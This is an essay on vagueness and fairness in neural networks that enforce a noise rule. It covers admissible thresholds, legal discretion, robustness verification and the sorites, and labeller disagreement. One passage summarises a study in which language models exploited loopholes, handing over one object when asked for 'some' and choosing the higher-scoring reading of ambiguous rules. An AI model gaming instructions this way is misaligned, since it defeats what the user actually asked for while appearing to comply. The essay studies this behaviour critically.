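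Engineers face a version of this dispute whenever a rule combines two vague conditions. Suppose a rule forbids music that is both loud and late at night, and a recording satisfies each condition to degree 0.6. Zadeh's rule for "and" gives 0.6, whereas multiplying the two degrees, an operation he also defined, gives 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first method flags the recording. On Edgington's view, the right value depends on whether counting the hour as late would make the same volume count as louder, so neither method is right in general. The value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and separate scores from two networks do not narrow this range.

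## The permissive view that any line within the admissible range complies

On the permissive view, an engineer following a rule against loud music has to get the clear cases right and stick to one line, but she can put that line anywhere between 60 and 80 decibels. Lines at 61 and 70 decibels both comply, although by the degree theorist's measure the line at 70 represents loudness almost twice as well.

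The permissive view starts from how people use vague words. Suppose a shop lines up 100 bottles by price, and bottle 50 is borderline expensive. According to *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics*, a competent speaker who is asked whether bottle 50 is expensive may answer yes, answer no, or decline to answer. Many philosophers accept this freedom, and Stewart Shapiro and Diana Raffman have each built a theory of vagueness around it.

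### Going either way

Shapiro thinks the meaning of "loud", the facts about sound and the setting (a library or a stadium, for example) together leave some cases open. UConn's *Vagueness in Context* (2006), a summary of his book of the same name, says a speaker can decide these cases either way "without sinning against the meaning of the words". Shapiro calls this open texture, a term he took from Friedrich Waismann. If music at 70 decibels is an open case and a competent speaker judges it loud, her judgement makes this true in that conversation.

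Eklund (2006), in a review of Shapiro's *Vagueness in Context*, distinguishes several things that "going either way" can mean. Most philosophers would agree that borderline sentences are in some way unsettled. Shapiro adds that the same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another. Crispin Wright goes further and holds that two people who know all the relevant facts can really disagree about a borderline case without either being at fault. For example, the inspectors' network flags music at 68 decibels and the appeals board's network passes it. On Shapiro's view the two verdicts need not conflict, because each can be true in its own context, whereas on Wright's view they conflict but neither is a mistake.

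Shapiro also accepts a form of tolerance, which poses a problem for the noise network. Anyone who competently judges a sound to be loud cannot, in the same context, competently judge a marginally different sound differently. People comply by retracting earlier judgments. When a listener hears music getting quieter and finally says "not loud", she changes the context and no longer stands by her judgments of the levels just before. The network makes no such revision, and it classifies 71.2 and 71.3 decibels in opposite ways in the same context.

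Gross (2009), in another review, *Vagueness in Context*, points out that Shapiro lets speakers suspend tolerance and draw a sharp boundary for a particular purpose. Someone who has to sort a row of coloured balls into two bins may make ball 134 the last red one, although it hardly differs from ball 135. A network that must flag or pass every recording is in the same position. No deterministic network can treat all neighbouring levels alike, so it would be odd to fault one merely for drawing a line. But Gross suspects that the sorter has also changed the standard of comparison, so that "red" means something like "at least as red as ball 134". If he is right, the network applies a close substitute for the word in the rule.

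### Stopping somewhere

Raffman's theory suits a sorting device better, because it concerns whole ways of applying a word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a word is vague if it has several equally permissible stopping places in a series, even when the context is fixed. Someone going down a series of ages from 60 to 20, and asking at each age whether a ballerina is old, may stop saying yes after 33, after 32 or after 31.5. She must stop somewhere, but no particular stopping place is required. "32 is old" is true relative to the ways of applying the word that reach 32, and false relative to the others. Each way has a last case, so tolerance fails on all of them and the sorites paradox does not arise. All 200 admissible thresholds for "loud" would be permissible stopping places in this sense.

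Raffman distinguishes a stopping place, which binds nobody, from a boundary, which would have legislative force. Speakers who failed to stop at a boundary would be making a mistake. If a critic describes music at 71.3 decibels as loud, her readers can still describe it as they like. The network's line, however, costs a bar owner $100. A theory of what speakers may say does not explain why she should pay because an engineer's network put the line at 71.3 and not at 73, so the permissive view also needs some law that does.

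### Discretion in the law

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a rule has a core of settled cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but roller skates fall in the penumbra. Hart thought that judges exercise discretion there, much as a legislature does, as Schauer (2018) explains. His critic Lon Fuller asked about a military truck that someone wants to put in the park as a memorial. Fuller was challenging the idea of a settled core, because he thought nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose. Schauer presumes that he largely agreed with Hart about the penumbra. The noise rule would face a similar challenge if a brass band played at 90 decibels at a state funeral. A network that flagged the music as loud would classify a clear case correctly, but fining the band might be absurd.

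Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that vague laws sometimes have no single right application. Courts then cannot decide by giving effect to what the law requires, and they cannot always treat like cases alike. But judges have an independent duty to resolve disputes. A judge can't send a bar owner and her neighbours home without a ruling because 70 decibels is borderline. A device that must flag or pass a recording must likewise give an answer, and this is probably the best argument for the permissive view. If a line has to be drawn and the rule does not specify where, drawing it within the admissible range cannot by itself breach the rule.

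More careful drafting would still leave some cases unclear. Endicott gives the example of an Ontario regulation that forbade taking a bullfrog unless its tibia was at least five centimetres long. A curved tibia might measure 4 centimetres with a ruler and 6 with a tape. A noise limit of 71.3 decibels would similarly leave open how far from the loudspeaker to measure and whether a single drumbeat counts.

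The legal permission does not depend on a particular theory of vagueness either. Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues that even an epistemicist can accept it. An epistemicist thinks there is an exact, unknowable fact about whether a skateboard is a vehicle, but can also think that the law lets a judge decide either way. So someone who believes in a hidden cut-off at 68.2 decibels could say that the network, which draws its line at 71.3, does everything the law requires, while denying that it complies exactly.

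### Sorensen's denial

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, Roy Sorensen denies that speakers have discretion over borderline cases. He contrasts these cases with alternative spellings. A professor who writes "judgment" does not become less confident when he learns that "judgement" is also correct. But if he says that Martha is a woman, and then learns that she is younger than she looks and is a borderline case, he retreats to saying that she might or might not be a woman. If "woman" were one of two permissible descriptions of her, this discovery should not have made him less confident. Similarly, someone who concedes that his ferry is borderline seaworthy is not free to believe that it is seaworthy.

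According to Eklund, Sorensen has also objected that people who judge borderline cases differently in different contexts may not be judging them correctly. Shapiro answers that in such cases, judging something to be so makes it so. Eklund doubts this. Speakers plausibly help determine whether the word "bald" is true of Harry, but they do not determine whether Harry is bald. Similarly, a network does not make music loud by flagging it as loud.

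These are good objections to asserting that music at 71.3 decibels is loud, but weaker objections to fining the bar that plays it. A harbour master must either let the ferry sail or keep it in port, and he can keep it there without believing it is unseaworthy. Likewise, the town can treat music at 71.3 decibels or above as loud when it issues fines. It can state the measured level and the line in its notices without claiming to have discovered where loudness begins. The permissive view is therefore more defensible as an account of what officials may do than of what speakers may say. But some networks still look unacceptable even when all their verdicts fall within the permitted range.

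### Scattered verdicts

If officials could go either way on each borderline case separately, the network that flags 65 decibels, passes 70 and flags 75 would be acceptable. With 199 borderline levels, there are $2^{199}$ ways to assign verdicts, or about $8\times10^{59}$. All of these have clear-case compliance, but a single line can produce only 200 of them.

Requiring a line within the admissible range rules out the rest, and in the simple example it solves the problem completely. Shapiro and Raffman can both accept this requirement. Shapiro requires judgements to respect the connections between cases, and Raffman's competent speakers don't apply "loud" in a way that skips from 65 to 75.

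Requiring a network's verdicts to fit a single precisification of "loud" is less effective for real music, where volume is not the only thing that counts. Some precisifications rank a recording at 70 decibels above one at 69 with a pounding bass, and others rank it below, so a network may flag either one and pass the other. With enough features to weigh, almost any set of verdicts will fit some contrived weighting. Sorensen's entry suggests a remedy, though he offers it as a description of how people assess precisifications in general. They look for simplicity, fruitfulness, and conservativeness, meaning that the new usage keeps most of the old. A weighting that needs a special exception for each song may respect every clear case and still be a poor candidate. How much simplicity to demand is also vague, but without some such limit the requirement excludes very little.

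### Bad reasons for an admissible line

Suppose the company that runs the network keeps a share of every fine, and sets the line at 62 decibels because that brings in the most money. Or suppose an engineer picks 71.3 because the clubs she likes play at 71 and the clubs of an immigrant group she dislikes play at 72. Both lines are admissible, and an honest engineer could have chosen either. Her network would give the same verdicts, so testing the verdicts would not reveal the motive.

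Bias is sometimes easier to detect. If the network flags hip-hop from 65 decibels and jazz from 75, then at 70 it flags hip-hop but passes jazz. If only the sound level matters, no single threshold produces both verdicts, so the network fails admissible-line compliance.

The noise rule forbids only loud music, as a defender of the permissive view can point out, and other laws cover greed and prejudice. But the permissive view is justified by appeal to legal discretion, which comes with duties. Caputo's *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's ideas to the training of AI models, describes a judge in the penumbra as looking to the social context and the goals behind the rule. If the council banned vehicles from the park to prevent high-speed accidents, bicycles may have to stay out but tricycles can come in.

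The philosopher Scott Soames, whose argument Silk discusses, makes the same point with skateboards. If the rule against vehicles is meant to reduce pollution, a judge should allow skateboards, but if it is meant to reduce overcrowding, she should ban them. Soames thinks epistemicists cannot justify both verdicts, because they believe the word "vehicle" already either covers skateboards or doesn't. Silk replies that the lawmakers' purpose may be one of the facts about use that determine what the word covers. Soames and Silk disagree about vagueness, but both let the purpose guide the verdict.

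If the town made its noise rule so that residents can sleep, the company's reason for choosing 62 doesn't justify the choice. That purpose will rarely settle the line to a tenth of a decibel. Every line from 64 to 69 may protect sleep about equally well, in which case it does no harm to choose among them by convenience or by lot. A line learned in training raises a further problem, because perhaps nobody had a reason for putting it where it is. The engineer can defend 71.3 only if she can explain why the labels she used are a sensible guide to what keeps people awake.

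### A line that moves

In March the network's line is at 71.3 decibels. In April the engineer retrains it and the line moves to 68. A bar that always plays music at 70 decibels was within the law in March and gets a fine in April, although neither the rule nor the music has changed. On the permissive view, both versions of the network comply with the rule, because both lines fall within the admissible range.

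Nobody would blame a speaker for drawing the line in different places on different occasions. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Unruly Words*, Raffman found experimental evidence of hysteresis in competent speakers, meaning that how they apply a vague word depends partly on what they have just been judging. In some contexts, though, people expect more consistency. In Sorensen's example, a professor accepts both spellings of "judgment" but scolds students who switch between them in one essay.

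Courts achieve constancy through precedent. On Caputo's account of Hart, each decided case helps to fix how later judges must read the rule, so people can increasingly predict the outcome. Suppose the only borderline cases so far are a pass at 69.0 decibels and a fine at 74.0. A later version of the network may put its line anywhere from 69.1 to 74.0, which leaves 50 of the 200 thresholds. Each new decision can narrow the range further. Shapiro's speakers, by contrast, have to reopen old cases to keep to tolerance as they judge new ones, which is harmless in conversation but would be intolerable in a system of fines. Precedent also has a drawback, since it would preserve the company's line at 62 just as firmly as a better one.

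A line that differs between users raises the same question. If two bars on one street play at 70 decibels and only one gets a fine, the verdicts taken together match no single precisification of "loud". An app that warns people about loud headphones, however, could reasonably use a different line for each listener. A library and a stadium can also have different lines, because "loud" has a different comparison class in each. The requirement that verdicts taken together fit one line must therefore specify which verdicts it covers. For fines, it should cover the verdicts from every version and for every user subject to the same rule, unless the town announces a change in advance.

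### Playing up to the line

Suppose a bar installs a music player programmed to play as loudly as the network allows. It plays everything at 71.2 decibels, just under the line. On the permissive view, the network is correct to pass every song.

Yet all of the bar's music is now borderline. If bars had previously played at levels spread evenly from 50 to 90 decibels, only about half of their music would have been borderline. The errors also stop averaging out, because the songs now all comply or all break the rule together. Music at 71.2 decibels is loud on 112 of the 200 admissible thresholds, so an epistemicist who thinks the hidden cut-off is equally likely to be at any of them must conclude that there is a 56 per cent chance that every song breaks the rule and a 44 per cent chance that none does.

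Language models can behave much like this player. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested 14 models with instructions that conflicted with a user's request. In one experiment, a model had 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 objects, such as pencils or gold rings. Its instructions were to keep as many as possible but to hand objects over on request, and the user then said "give me some". Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave away one, even when it had 10,000. When asked what the user wanted, both models always answered "more than one", so they had not misunderstood the request. The objects' prices did not affect how many they gave, though a person would presumably give away paper clips more freely than sports cars.

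Another experiment used a card game with rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be read as "(A and B) or C" or as "A and (B or C)". Each rule appeared twice with the point values swapped, so a model that kept to one reading would score 50 on average, and a model that always chose the higher-scoring reading would score 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.8, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.7 and GPT-4o 55.3. In one case Claude calculated that its card earned 10 points, looked for another valid reading, and claimed 90. A similar experiment with tax rules is harder to interpret, because many of the models treated lower tax payments as what the government would prefer.

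Admissible-line compliance would rule out the behaviour in the card game, because no single reading of the rule produces both verdicts that a loophole-seeking model needs. But it would permit a model that gives away one pencil every time, because that model reads "some" consistently, at the very edge of what the word allows. It would permit the music player at 71.2 decibels for the same reason.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about vague rules. Bracketing involves ambiguity rather than vagueness, each test was a single exchange, and the models are now old. The researchers also told the models to keep as much as they could, so the results don't show that a model would look for loopholes without such a goal. But many people will give their systems goals like that, and more capable systems should be better at reaching the edge of a rule.

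Keeping the line secret would not help much, since eight trials are enough to find it. The town would do better to choose the line according to how bars respond to it. Its exact position matters little if hardly anyone plays near it, but if everyone plays just under it, the town should set it just above a level it would be content to hear all night. At the extreme, a line at 60.1 decibels would keep those bars at 60.0, which is clearly not loud, but the town would also fine bars that happen to play at 65 without trying to exploit the line.

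### Unequal stakes

The noise rule may also apply next to a hospital, where passing loud music does much more harm than flagging music that isn't loud. Suppose a wrong pass is $k$ times as bad as a wrong flag, and the chance that music is loud again rises evenly from 0 at 60 decibels to 1 at 80. Flagging is better when $k$ times this chance exceeds the chance that the music is not loud, so the best line is at

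$$c^{*}=60+\frac{20}{k+1}$$

The costs below count one decibel of wrong flags as 1.

| How many times worse a wrong pass is | Best line (decibels) | Expected cost there | Expected cost at 71.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 65 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 62 | 9.0 | 30.6 |

When a wrong pass is nine times worse than the opposite error, the network's line results in more than three times as much loss as the best line. The network's line is still admissible, so under the permissive view alone the hospital has no grounds for complaint. Similarly, the harbour master should keep a borderline ferry in port, because drowned passengers are much worse than a cancelled crossing.

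The best line never drops below 60 decibels, however large $k$ becomes. If patients need protection from music at 55, which is clearly not loud, the town has to write a new rule.

### Who chooses

The formula needs a value for $k$, which acoustic measurements can't determine, and bar owners and patients will disagree about it. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such choices are political, and that mathematics alone cannot settle what a vague aim like "safety" requires of a system. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of parity, in which two options are on a par when neither is better and they are not equal, though the choice between them may matter a great deal. They extend Chang's idea from one person's decisions to groups with different interests and unequal power, and conclude that developers should not make the choice on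 everyone else's behalf.

Dobbe and colleagues also match three views of vagueness with three kinds of feedback that designers seek. They pair epistemicism with learning people's preferences from their behaviour. They pair the view that the world has no privileged boundaries with refusing to let a system classify people at all, and the view that communities settle meanings by agreement with correcting unfair outcomes. They think each is incomplete. The first pairing is doubtful because they take epistemicists to expect more information to help locate the boundary, and the epistemicist Williamson does not expect this. Their political argument does not depend on these pairings.

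They recommend a continuing exchange with the people a system affects. These people need "exit", a real chance to stop using the system, or "voice", a channel for objections that can change it. Developers should treat dissent as useful information and keep open the option of not building the system. A bar owner cannot exit from a noise rule without closing or moving her bar, so she depends on voice.

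One reply is that a fair procedure can select the line. If 200 lines comply, the town does not have to discover a single correct one, so it can vote even if voting is a poor way to discover facts. Suppose five residents want the line at 62, 64, 68, 75 and 79 decibels, and each prefers lines closer to her own favourite. The line at 68 then wins a majority vote against any other line, because three of the five want it at 68 or lower and three want it at 68 or higher. A vote for 85, however, would amend the rule, because it would permit music that is clearly loud.

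Voting works less well when the line depends on bass and the hour as well as volume, because there may then be no option that beats all the others. Majorities can also ignore minorities, which is Caputo's complaint about Anthropic's Collective Constitution, a project that asked members of the public to vote on principles for a language model. He adds that people can agree on a principle without agreeing on what it means, so he would have them judge concrete examples too. Residents could listen to recordings at 64, 70 and 76 decibels and say which deserve a fine, and they might agree on the answers for different reasons. Caputo has not tested the idea, and he worries that a model asked to generate the examples would produce mostly typical ones. That would leave out the borderline cases, which matter most for a vague rule.

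Dobbe and colleagues could accept most of this and still object that deciding who votes, on which options and how often is also political. They are right that a single vote does not settle the matter, but their argument concerns who may choose the line. An engineer who imposes a line at 68 decibels without asking anyone wrongly makes a decision that belongs to other people. Her line still classifies every sound as it would if the town had voted for it, and it fits the meaning of "loud" equally well.

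### The conditions that the view needs

The permissive view is right that a network does not break the rule merely by drawing its line at 71.3 decibels rather than elsewhere in the range. But a network that issues fines must meet further conditions. Its verdicts must fit one reasonably simple precisification across all the versions and users that the rule covers, and the line should move only with notice. Someone with authority over the rule must choose or approve the line on the basis of the rule's purpose and the harm that each kind of mistake does, and should assume that some people will make as much noise as it allows. The people affected must be able to object.

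An engineer can test whether the verdicts fit a single line. When the town chooses 71.3, it has to record who made the choice and why, because she cannot learn that from the verdicts.

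## Robustness requirements and the sorites paradox

Theories of vagueness disagree about tolerance, the principle that a tiny change never affects whether a vague word applies. Engineers often require that tiny changes to an input not affect a neural network's classification, for reasons unrelated to vagueness. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog can make a network classify it as a cat, and attackers can search for such altered images, which engineers call adversarial examples.

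A network $F$ is locally robust at an input $x$ if no change of at most $\varepsilon$ alters its verdict:

$$\forall x'\;\bigl(|x-x'|\le\varepsilon\;\rightarrow\;F(x')=F(x)\bigr)$$

With a radius $\varepsilon$ of half a decibel, the noise network is robust at 85 decibels, because it flags everything from 84.5 to 85.5. It is not robust at 71.0, because it does not flag that level but flags 71.5.

### Robustness at every input

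It is tempting to demand this everywhere, which gives the simplest definition of global robustness:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\bigl(|x-y|\le\varepsilon\;\rightarrow\;F(x)=F(y)\bigr)$$

Requiring robustness everywhere is a mathematical form of tolerance, applied to the predicate "flagged by the network", and it leads to the same sorites reasoning. If a network is robust everywhere with a radius of half a decibel and passes music at 50 decibels, it must also pass music at 50.5, then at 51, and after 80 steps at 90. Such a network classifies every level the same way. A smaller radius only makes the proof longer. With a radius of a thousandth of a decibel, it takes 40,000 steps. For photographs, the steps can gradually blend one picture into another.

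Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov suggest that people find the sorites persuasive because nobody can justify putting a line at one exact point rather than another nearby, and people mistake this for a reason to think there is no line. An engineer could make the same mistake about a neural network. She cannot justify a change of verdict between 71.2 and 71.3 decibels, or between any other two neighbouring values, but the network has to change its verdict somewhere.

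### Certificates for single inputs

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove three results about classifiers that take real-valued inputs and give at least two different outputs. No such classifier is globally robust, however small the radius. Each has some input at which it is not even locally robust. Nobody can certify its robustness if a certificate has to guarantee a constant output around every input. All three results hold because the output must change somewhere between an input in one class and an input in another.

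One example is a classifier trained on 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1.0 in the other. Its decision boundary is at about 0.6946, roughly 0.0054 from the nearest training point, 0.7. An engineer who checked robustness only at the five training points, with a radius smaller than that distance, would find no failure. At the boundary itself, the classifier fails the check for any radius above zero.

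Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that researchers are always wrong to declare a classifier robust after sampling some inputs, but this is too strong. A certificate for 0.7 with a radius of 0.005 is true, and useful to anyone whose input is 0.7. The mistake is to infer from it that the classifier is robust elsewhere. The noise network is robust at every clear case with a radius of 8.7 decibels. This determines how it classifies levels up to 68.7 decibels and from 71.3 decibels up, but not the levels in between.

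Rounding the inputs does not help either. If the meter reports tenths of a decibel, a radius of 0.05 around any reading contains no other, so every network is trivially robust. A radius of 0.1 includes the adjacent readings, so the chain of steps returns.

A radius that depends on the input avoids the chain, though engineers usually want one fixed radius. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov imagine a conversation in which Eubulides tries to trap Alex. She agrees that, below the line, a small enough increase makes no difference, but she chooses how small only after hearing the number. At 70 decibels she can allow any increase below 1.3, and at 71.2 any increase below 0.1. If each step covers half the remaining distance, even infinitely many steps never reach 71.3. The noise network is robust in this weaker sense at every level except 71.3 itself, where any decrease changes the verdict.

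### The classificatory sorites

Decibels have a natural measure of distance, but it is less clear what counts as a small change to a written comment. The result does not require such a measure. *A note on the reverse mathematics of the sorites* (Dzhafarov 2016) precisely states the theorem about similar inputs that Dzhafarov had proved earlier with Ehtibar Dzhafarov, in their work on what they call the classificatory sorites. Each input has one or more "vicinities", sets of inputs that are close to it in some sense. An input belongs to all its own vicinities, but closeness need not be a number, and one input can be close to another without the reverse being true. Two inputs are connected if, whichever vicinity we choose for every input, a finite chain of overlapping vicinities leads from one to the other.

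The theorem is that if two connected inputs get different verdicts, then some input has different verdicts in every vicinity around it. To prove it, suppose instead that every input has a vicinity with only one verdict in it, and choose such a vicinity for each. A finite chain of these vicinities then links the two connected inputs. Neighbouring vicinities in the chain share an input, so they have the same verdict. The two connected inputs must therefore get the same verdict, which contradicts the assumption that their verdicts differ.

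Suppose two comments are close if replacing one word with a near-synonym turns one into the other. If a series of such replacements turns a polite comment into an abusive one, a classifier that labels those two comments differently must also give different labels to at least one pair of close comments in the series.

### A "no verdict" output

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, accept that no useful classifier can be robust at every input, so they weaken the requirement. They add an output, ⊥, that means "no verdict". Two outputs agree if they are the same or at least one is ⊥. A network is globally robust in their sense if any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other get outputs that agree. Such a network may classify one input and give no verdict on a nearly identical one, but it must not assign the two to different classes.

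Leino and colleagues use a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a score can change per unit of change in the input, to decide when a network should withhold a verdict. Suppose the noise network gives "not loud" a constant raw score of 0 and "loud" a raw score of $(x-71.3)/2$, which produces its S-shaped curve. A change of half a decibel then moves the score for "loud" by at most 0.25, and the network gives no verdict if the winning score leads by that much or less. At 73 decibels "loud" leads by 0.85, so the network flags the music. At 71.5 decibels it leads by only 0.1, so the network gives no verdict. The network passes everything below 70.8 decibels, gives no verdict from 70.8 to 71.8, and flags everything above, so any sound it passes is more than a decibel quieter than any sound it flags.

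A network that always output ⊥ would also meet the definition, so training always counts ⊥ as incorrect. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with a fairly large radius, the researchers' network classified 63 per cent of the images both correctly and with certified robustness. They hope the network will output ⊥ mostly on inputs unlike any real data. This is reasonable for digits, since few people write a figure halfway between a 3 and an 8, but less so for loudness, because real music occurs at every level from 60 to 80 decibels.

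The impossibility proof does not apply to the new requirement because agreement is not transitive. "Pass" agrees with "no verdict", and "no verdict" agrees with "flag", but "pass" does not agree with "flag". Along the chain from 50 to 90 decibels, each output agrees with the next, but the outputs at the two ends disagree.

### Strict and tolerant truth

A logic of vagueness has almost the same structure. *Tolerant, Classical, Strict* (Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, 2012) starts from a sharp line, such as a person might draw if told to separate the tall people in a group from the rest. A sound is strictly loud if every sound similar to it is on the loud side of the line, and tolerantly loud if at least one is. If the line is at 71.3 decibels and sounds within half a decibel of each other count as similar, music is strictly loud from 71.8 up and tolerantly loud from 70.8 up. "Strictly loud"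 thus means "flagged and locally robust". Borderline cases are both tolerantly loud and tolerantly not loud, and they are almost exactly the levels on which the modified network gives no verdict.

In strict-tolerant logic, an argument is valid if strictly true premises always lead to a tolerantly true conclusion. Tolerance is then valid, but one cannot apply it indefinitely. For example, in a series that descends in steps of half a decibel, music at 72.0 decibels is strictly loud and music at 71.5 and 71.0 is tolerantly loud, but music at 70.5 is not. The logic guarantees only two steps, because a further step needs a strictly true premise and the previous step may have delivered only a tolerantly true one. Every classically valid argument, including modus ponens, remains valid.

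In *Tolerant reasoning*, Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2021) describe tolerance as a soft rule that people can legitimately use with some care. They consider Williamson's outright rejection of tolerance too drastic because it overlooks how much people rely on the rule in everyday judgement. They also discuss an alternative that lets a person apply the rule as many times as she likes until she learns something that conflicts with the conclusion. Someone who knew only that music at 60 decibels is not loud could then infer the same about 65, but she could no longer infer it about 79 once she learned that 79.1 is loud.

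This logic explains how people can rely on tolerance without contradicting themselves, but it does not remove the exact line. It assumes both that line and an exact relation of similarity, so its borderline cases have exact edges. The four philosophers acknowledge that their account therefore covers only first-order vagueness.

### The edges of "no verdict"

The network with a third output also has sharp boundaries. It passes music at 70.7 decibels and gives no verdict at 70.8. Dzhafarov's theorem applies to any number of outputs, so adding a fourth or fifth would not remove them.

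Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tolerance and degrees of truth* that whether this still counts as a jolt depends on what the third output means. If a middle status requires its own response, such as "indeterminate", two nearly identical cases on either side of its edge must get different responses. The two cases can get the same response if the middle status allows either of the ordinary ones. The town could allow either response by sending unresolved recordings to an inspector who may pass or flag them. Bars at 70.7 and 70.8 decibels might then both avoid a fine.

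If the town fines every bar whose music the network flags and no others, "no verdict" has the same effect as "pass". The $100 fine then starts just above 71.8 decibels instead of at 71.3, and the jump is as large as before.

The band in which the network gives no verdict is centered on the network's own decision boundary, so it may not match the borderline range of "loud". To cover 60 to 80 decibels, the radius would have to be 11.3 decibels. The band would then extend to 82.6 decibels, and the network would give no verdict on some music that is clearly loud.

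### Robustness at high confidence

Another solution is to require robustness only where the network is confident. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) look for the lowest confidence at which no permitted change alters the verdict. They measure confidence by how far the highest raw score exceeds the next highest, but the probabilities used so far work equally well here. For the noise network and a radius of half a decibel, the lowest confidence is about 0.56, the network's probability at 71.8 decibels. For a radius of 5 decibels, it is about 0.92.

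Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this too strict. Suppose a network is 95 per cent confident that a picture shows a dog and, after a tiny change to the picture, 60 per cent confident that it shows a cat. If users ignore verdicts below 80 per cent confidence, the new verdict does little harm. They count a change of verdict as a failure only if the network is confident both times. For the noise network, this lowers the required confidence from 0.56 to about 0.53.

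A guarantee of this kind can fail to cover any valid input. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) reports the lowest confidence sufficient for the guarantee in networks trained on Adult, a standard set of census data. When the permitted changes were large, no valid input reached that confidence. High confidence also doesn't make a verdict correct. A network with the same curve shifted to 85 decibels would have the same guarantee, but it would pass music at 81 decibels with high confidence.

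A further option is to limit changes in the score and ignore the verdict:

$$|x-y|\le\varepsilon\;\rightarrow\;|s(x)-s(y)|\le\delta$$

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a global requirement with these two parameters. The requirement closely resembles Smith's principle of closeness, with scores in place of degrees of truth. The noise network meets it, since half a decibel never changes its score by more than about 0.06. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a small difference in score can still change the verdict, as it does between 71.2 and 71.3 decibels. Their objection is right if the town acts on verdicts, but has little force if it sets fines in proportion to the score.

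### What verification tools can check

Global requirements are hard to verify because they compare two runs of a network on different inputs. Even local robustness can take a long time to prove. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), the time exact methods need can grow exponentially with network size. Faster methods overestimate how far the output might move, so they sometimes fail to certify a robust input.

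These failures are hard to recognise without knowing the right answer. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) supplies test cases with known answers. One method uses networks whose boundary is the set of solutions to a polynomial equation, places an input just to one side of it, and proves that no other part of the boundary comes within the radius.

Athavale and colleagues report that tools for local robustness handle networks with thousands of neurons, whereas the best earlier tool for their kind of global robustness handled only 15. Their tool handles networks with 500 neurons, including designs used to classify particles at CERN and to recognise human activity from wearable devices. It improves on analysing two runs of a network separately by tracking the difference between them from layer to layer. In a small example with two identical copies of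 a network and identical inputs, separate bounds allow the outputs to differ by as much as 1, while the joint method proves that they are equal.

Sampling is faster but can miss the worst case. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen asked how confident a network must be that an image shows a 2 to guarantee that blacking out a small square in the middle won't change its answer to 3. Their tool found the exact value within three hours. The sampling methods suggested a value only a third as high, and at that confidence the square could still change the answer to 3.

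An engineer could therefore verify a small network that takes the sound level as its input, but a language model that judges whether comments are toxic is far larger than anything these global tools have handled.

### Flips among borderline and clear cases

The significance of a robustness failure depends on where it occurs. Suppose a network meant to flag loud music flags it at 85.0 decibels but passes it at 85.1. On every theory in this debate, the network is wrong to pass 85.1, because music at that level is clearly loud. A network that passed both levels would be more robust but worse, because it would misclassify both.

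The change between 71.2 and 71.3 decibels is harder to assess. An epistemicist has no objection to a sudden change as such, since she thinks the rule itself has one. If the cut-off is at 68.2, a network that is robust there with a radius of 0.1 gives 68.1 and 68.2 the same verdict, and so must be wrong about one of them. Exact compliance thus requires a failure of robustness at the cut-off. (The "no verdict" band may look like Williamson's margin for error, but it surrounds the network's line and not the cut-off.)

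Supervaluationists and defenders of the permissive view can accept a sudden change inside the borderline range, since every admissible way of drawing the line produces one. Degree theorists object to the change, and requiring a wider robustness radius would not remove it.

Robustness also does not ensure that a network's verdicts fit a single cutoff. A network that flags 65 decibels, passes 70 and flags 75 could be locally robust at all three levels.

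### Networks that change too little

A network can also be too insensitive. If an engineer required robustness at 60 decibels with a radius of 25, the network would have to classify music at 85 decibels the same way as music at 60. In text, even a radius of one word can be too large. "I will not hurt you" and "I will hurt you" differ by one word, and a network that had to classify them the same way could not distinguish the threat from the reassurance.

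*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three tests that researchers often use. The first requires the verdict to stay the same around an input, the second requires it to match the correct verdict for the original input, and the third, which is the strictest, requires it to be correct for each changed input. Suppose again that the cut-off is at 68.2 decibels, and test the noise network at 68.0 with a radius of half a decibel. The network accepts every sound from 67.5 to 68.5. Its verdict stays the same and is correct for the original sound, so it meets the first two requirements. But the verdict is wrong from 68.2 to 68.5, and only the third test detects this. Li and colleagues call the chance of meeting such an input, near the true boundary but not near the network's, "ground truth boundary risk".

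That risk is well defined only if there is a true boundary, and even an epistemicist could not calculate the risk for "loud". Li and colleagues suggest using a program that experts help to design to generate test inputs well away from true boundaries. For "loud", this would mean testing only clear cases. The experts would still have to decide which recordings are clear, and they might disagree.

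## Measuring where people and models disagree about a rule

An engineer who wants to test a network only on clear cases must first find out which cases are clear. In the noise example, the borderline levels lie between 60 and 80 decibels by stipulation, but no real town has such figures in advance. The engineer can estimate them by playing recordings to many people and seeing where they disagree. The estimate is only partly reliable, because people disagree for several reasons and the usual way of collecting labels does not separate them.

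### Why labellers disagree

Suppose 100 people hear music at 70 decibels, and 51 call it loud. They may be split because the case is borderline, or because the instructions left out the context and some listeners imagined a nightclub while others imagined a bedroom. Some may have clicked without listening. Residents who want to sleep may also apply "loud" more readily than bar owners do. A majority vote labels the recording "loud" whatever the reason for the split, just as it would if all 100 people had called it loud.

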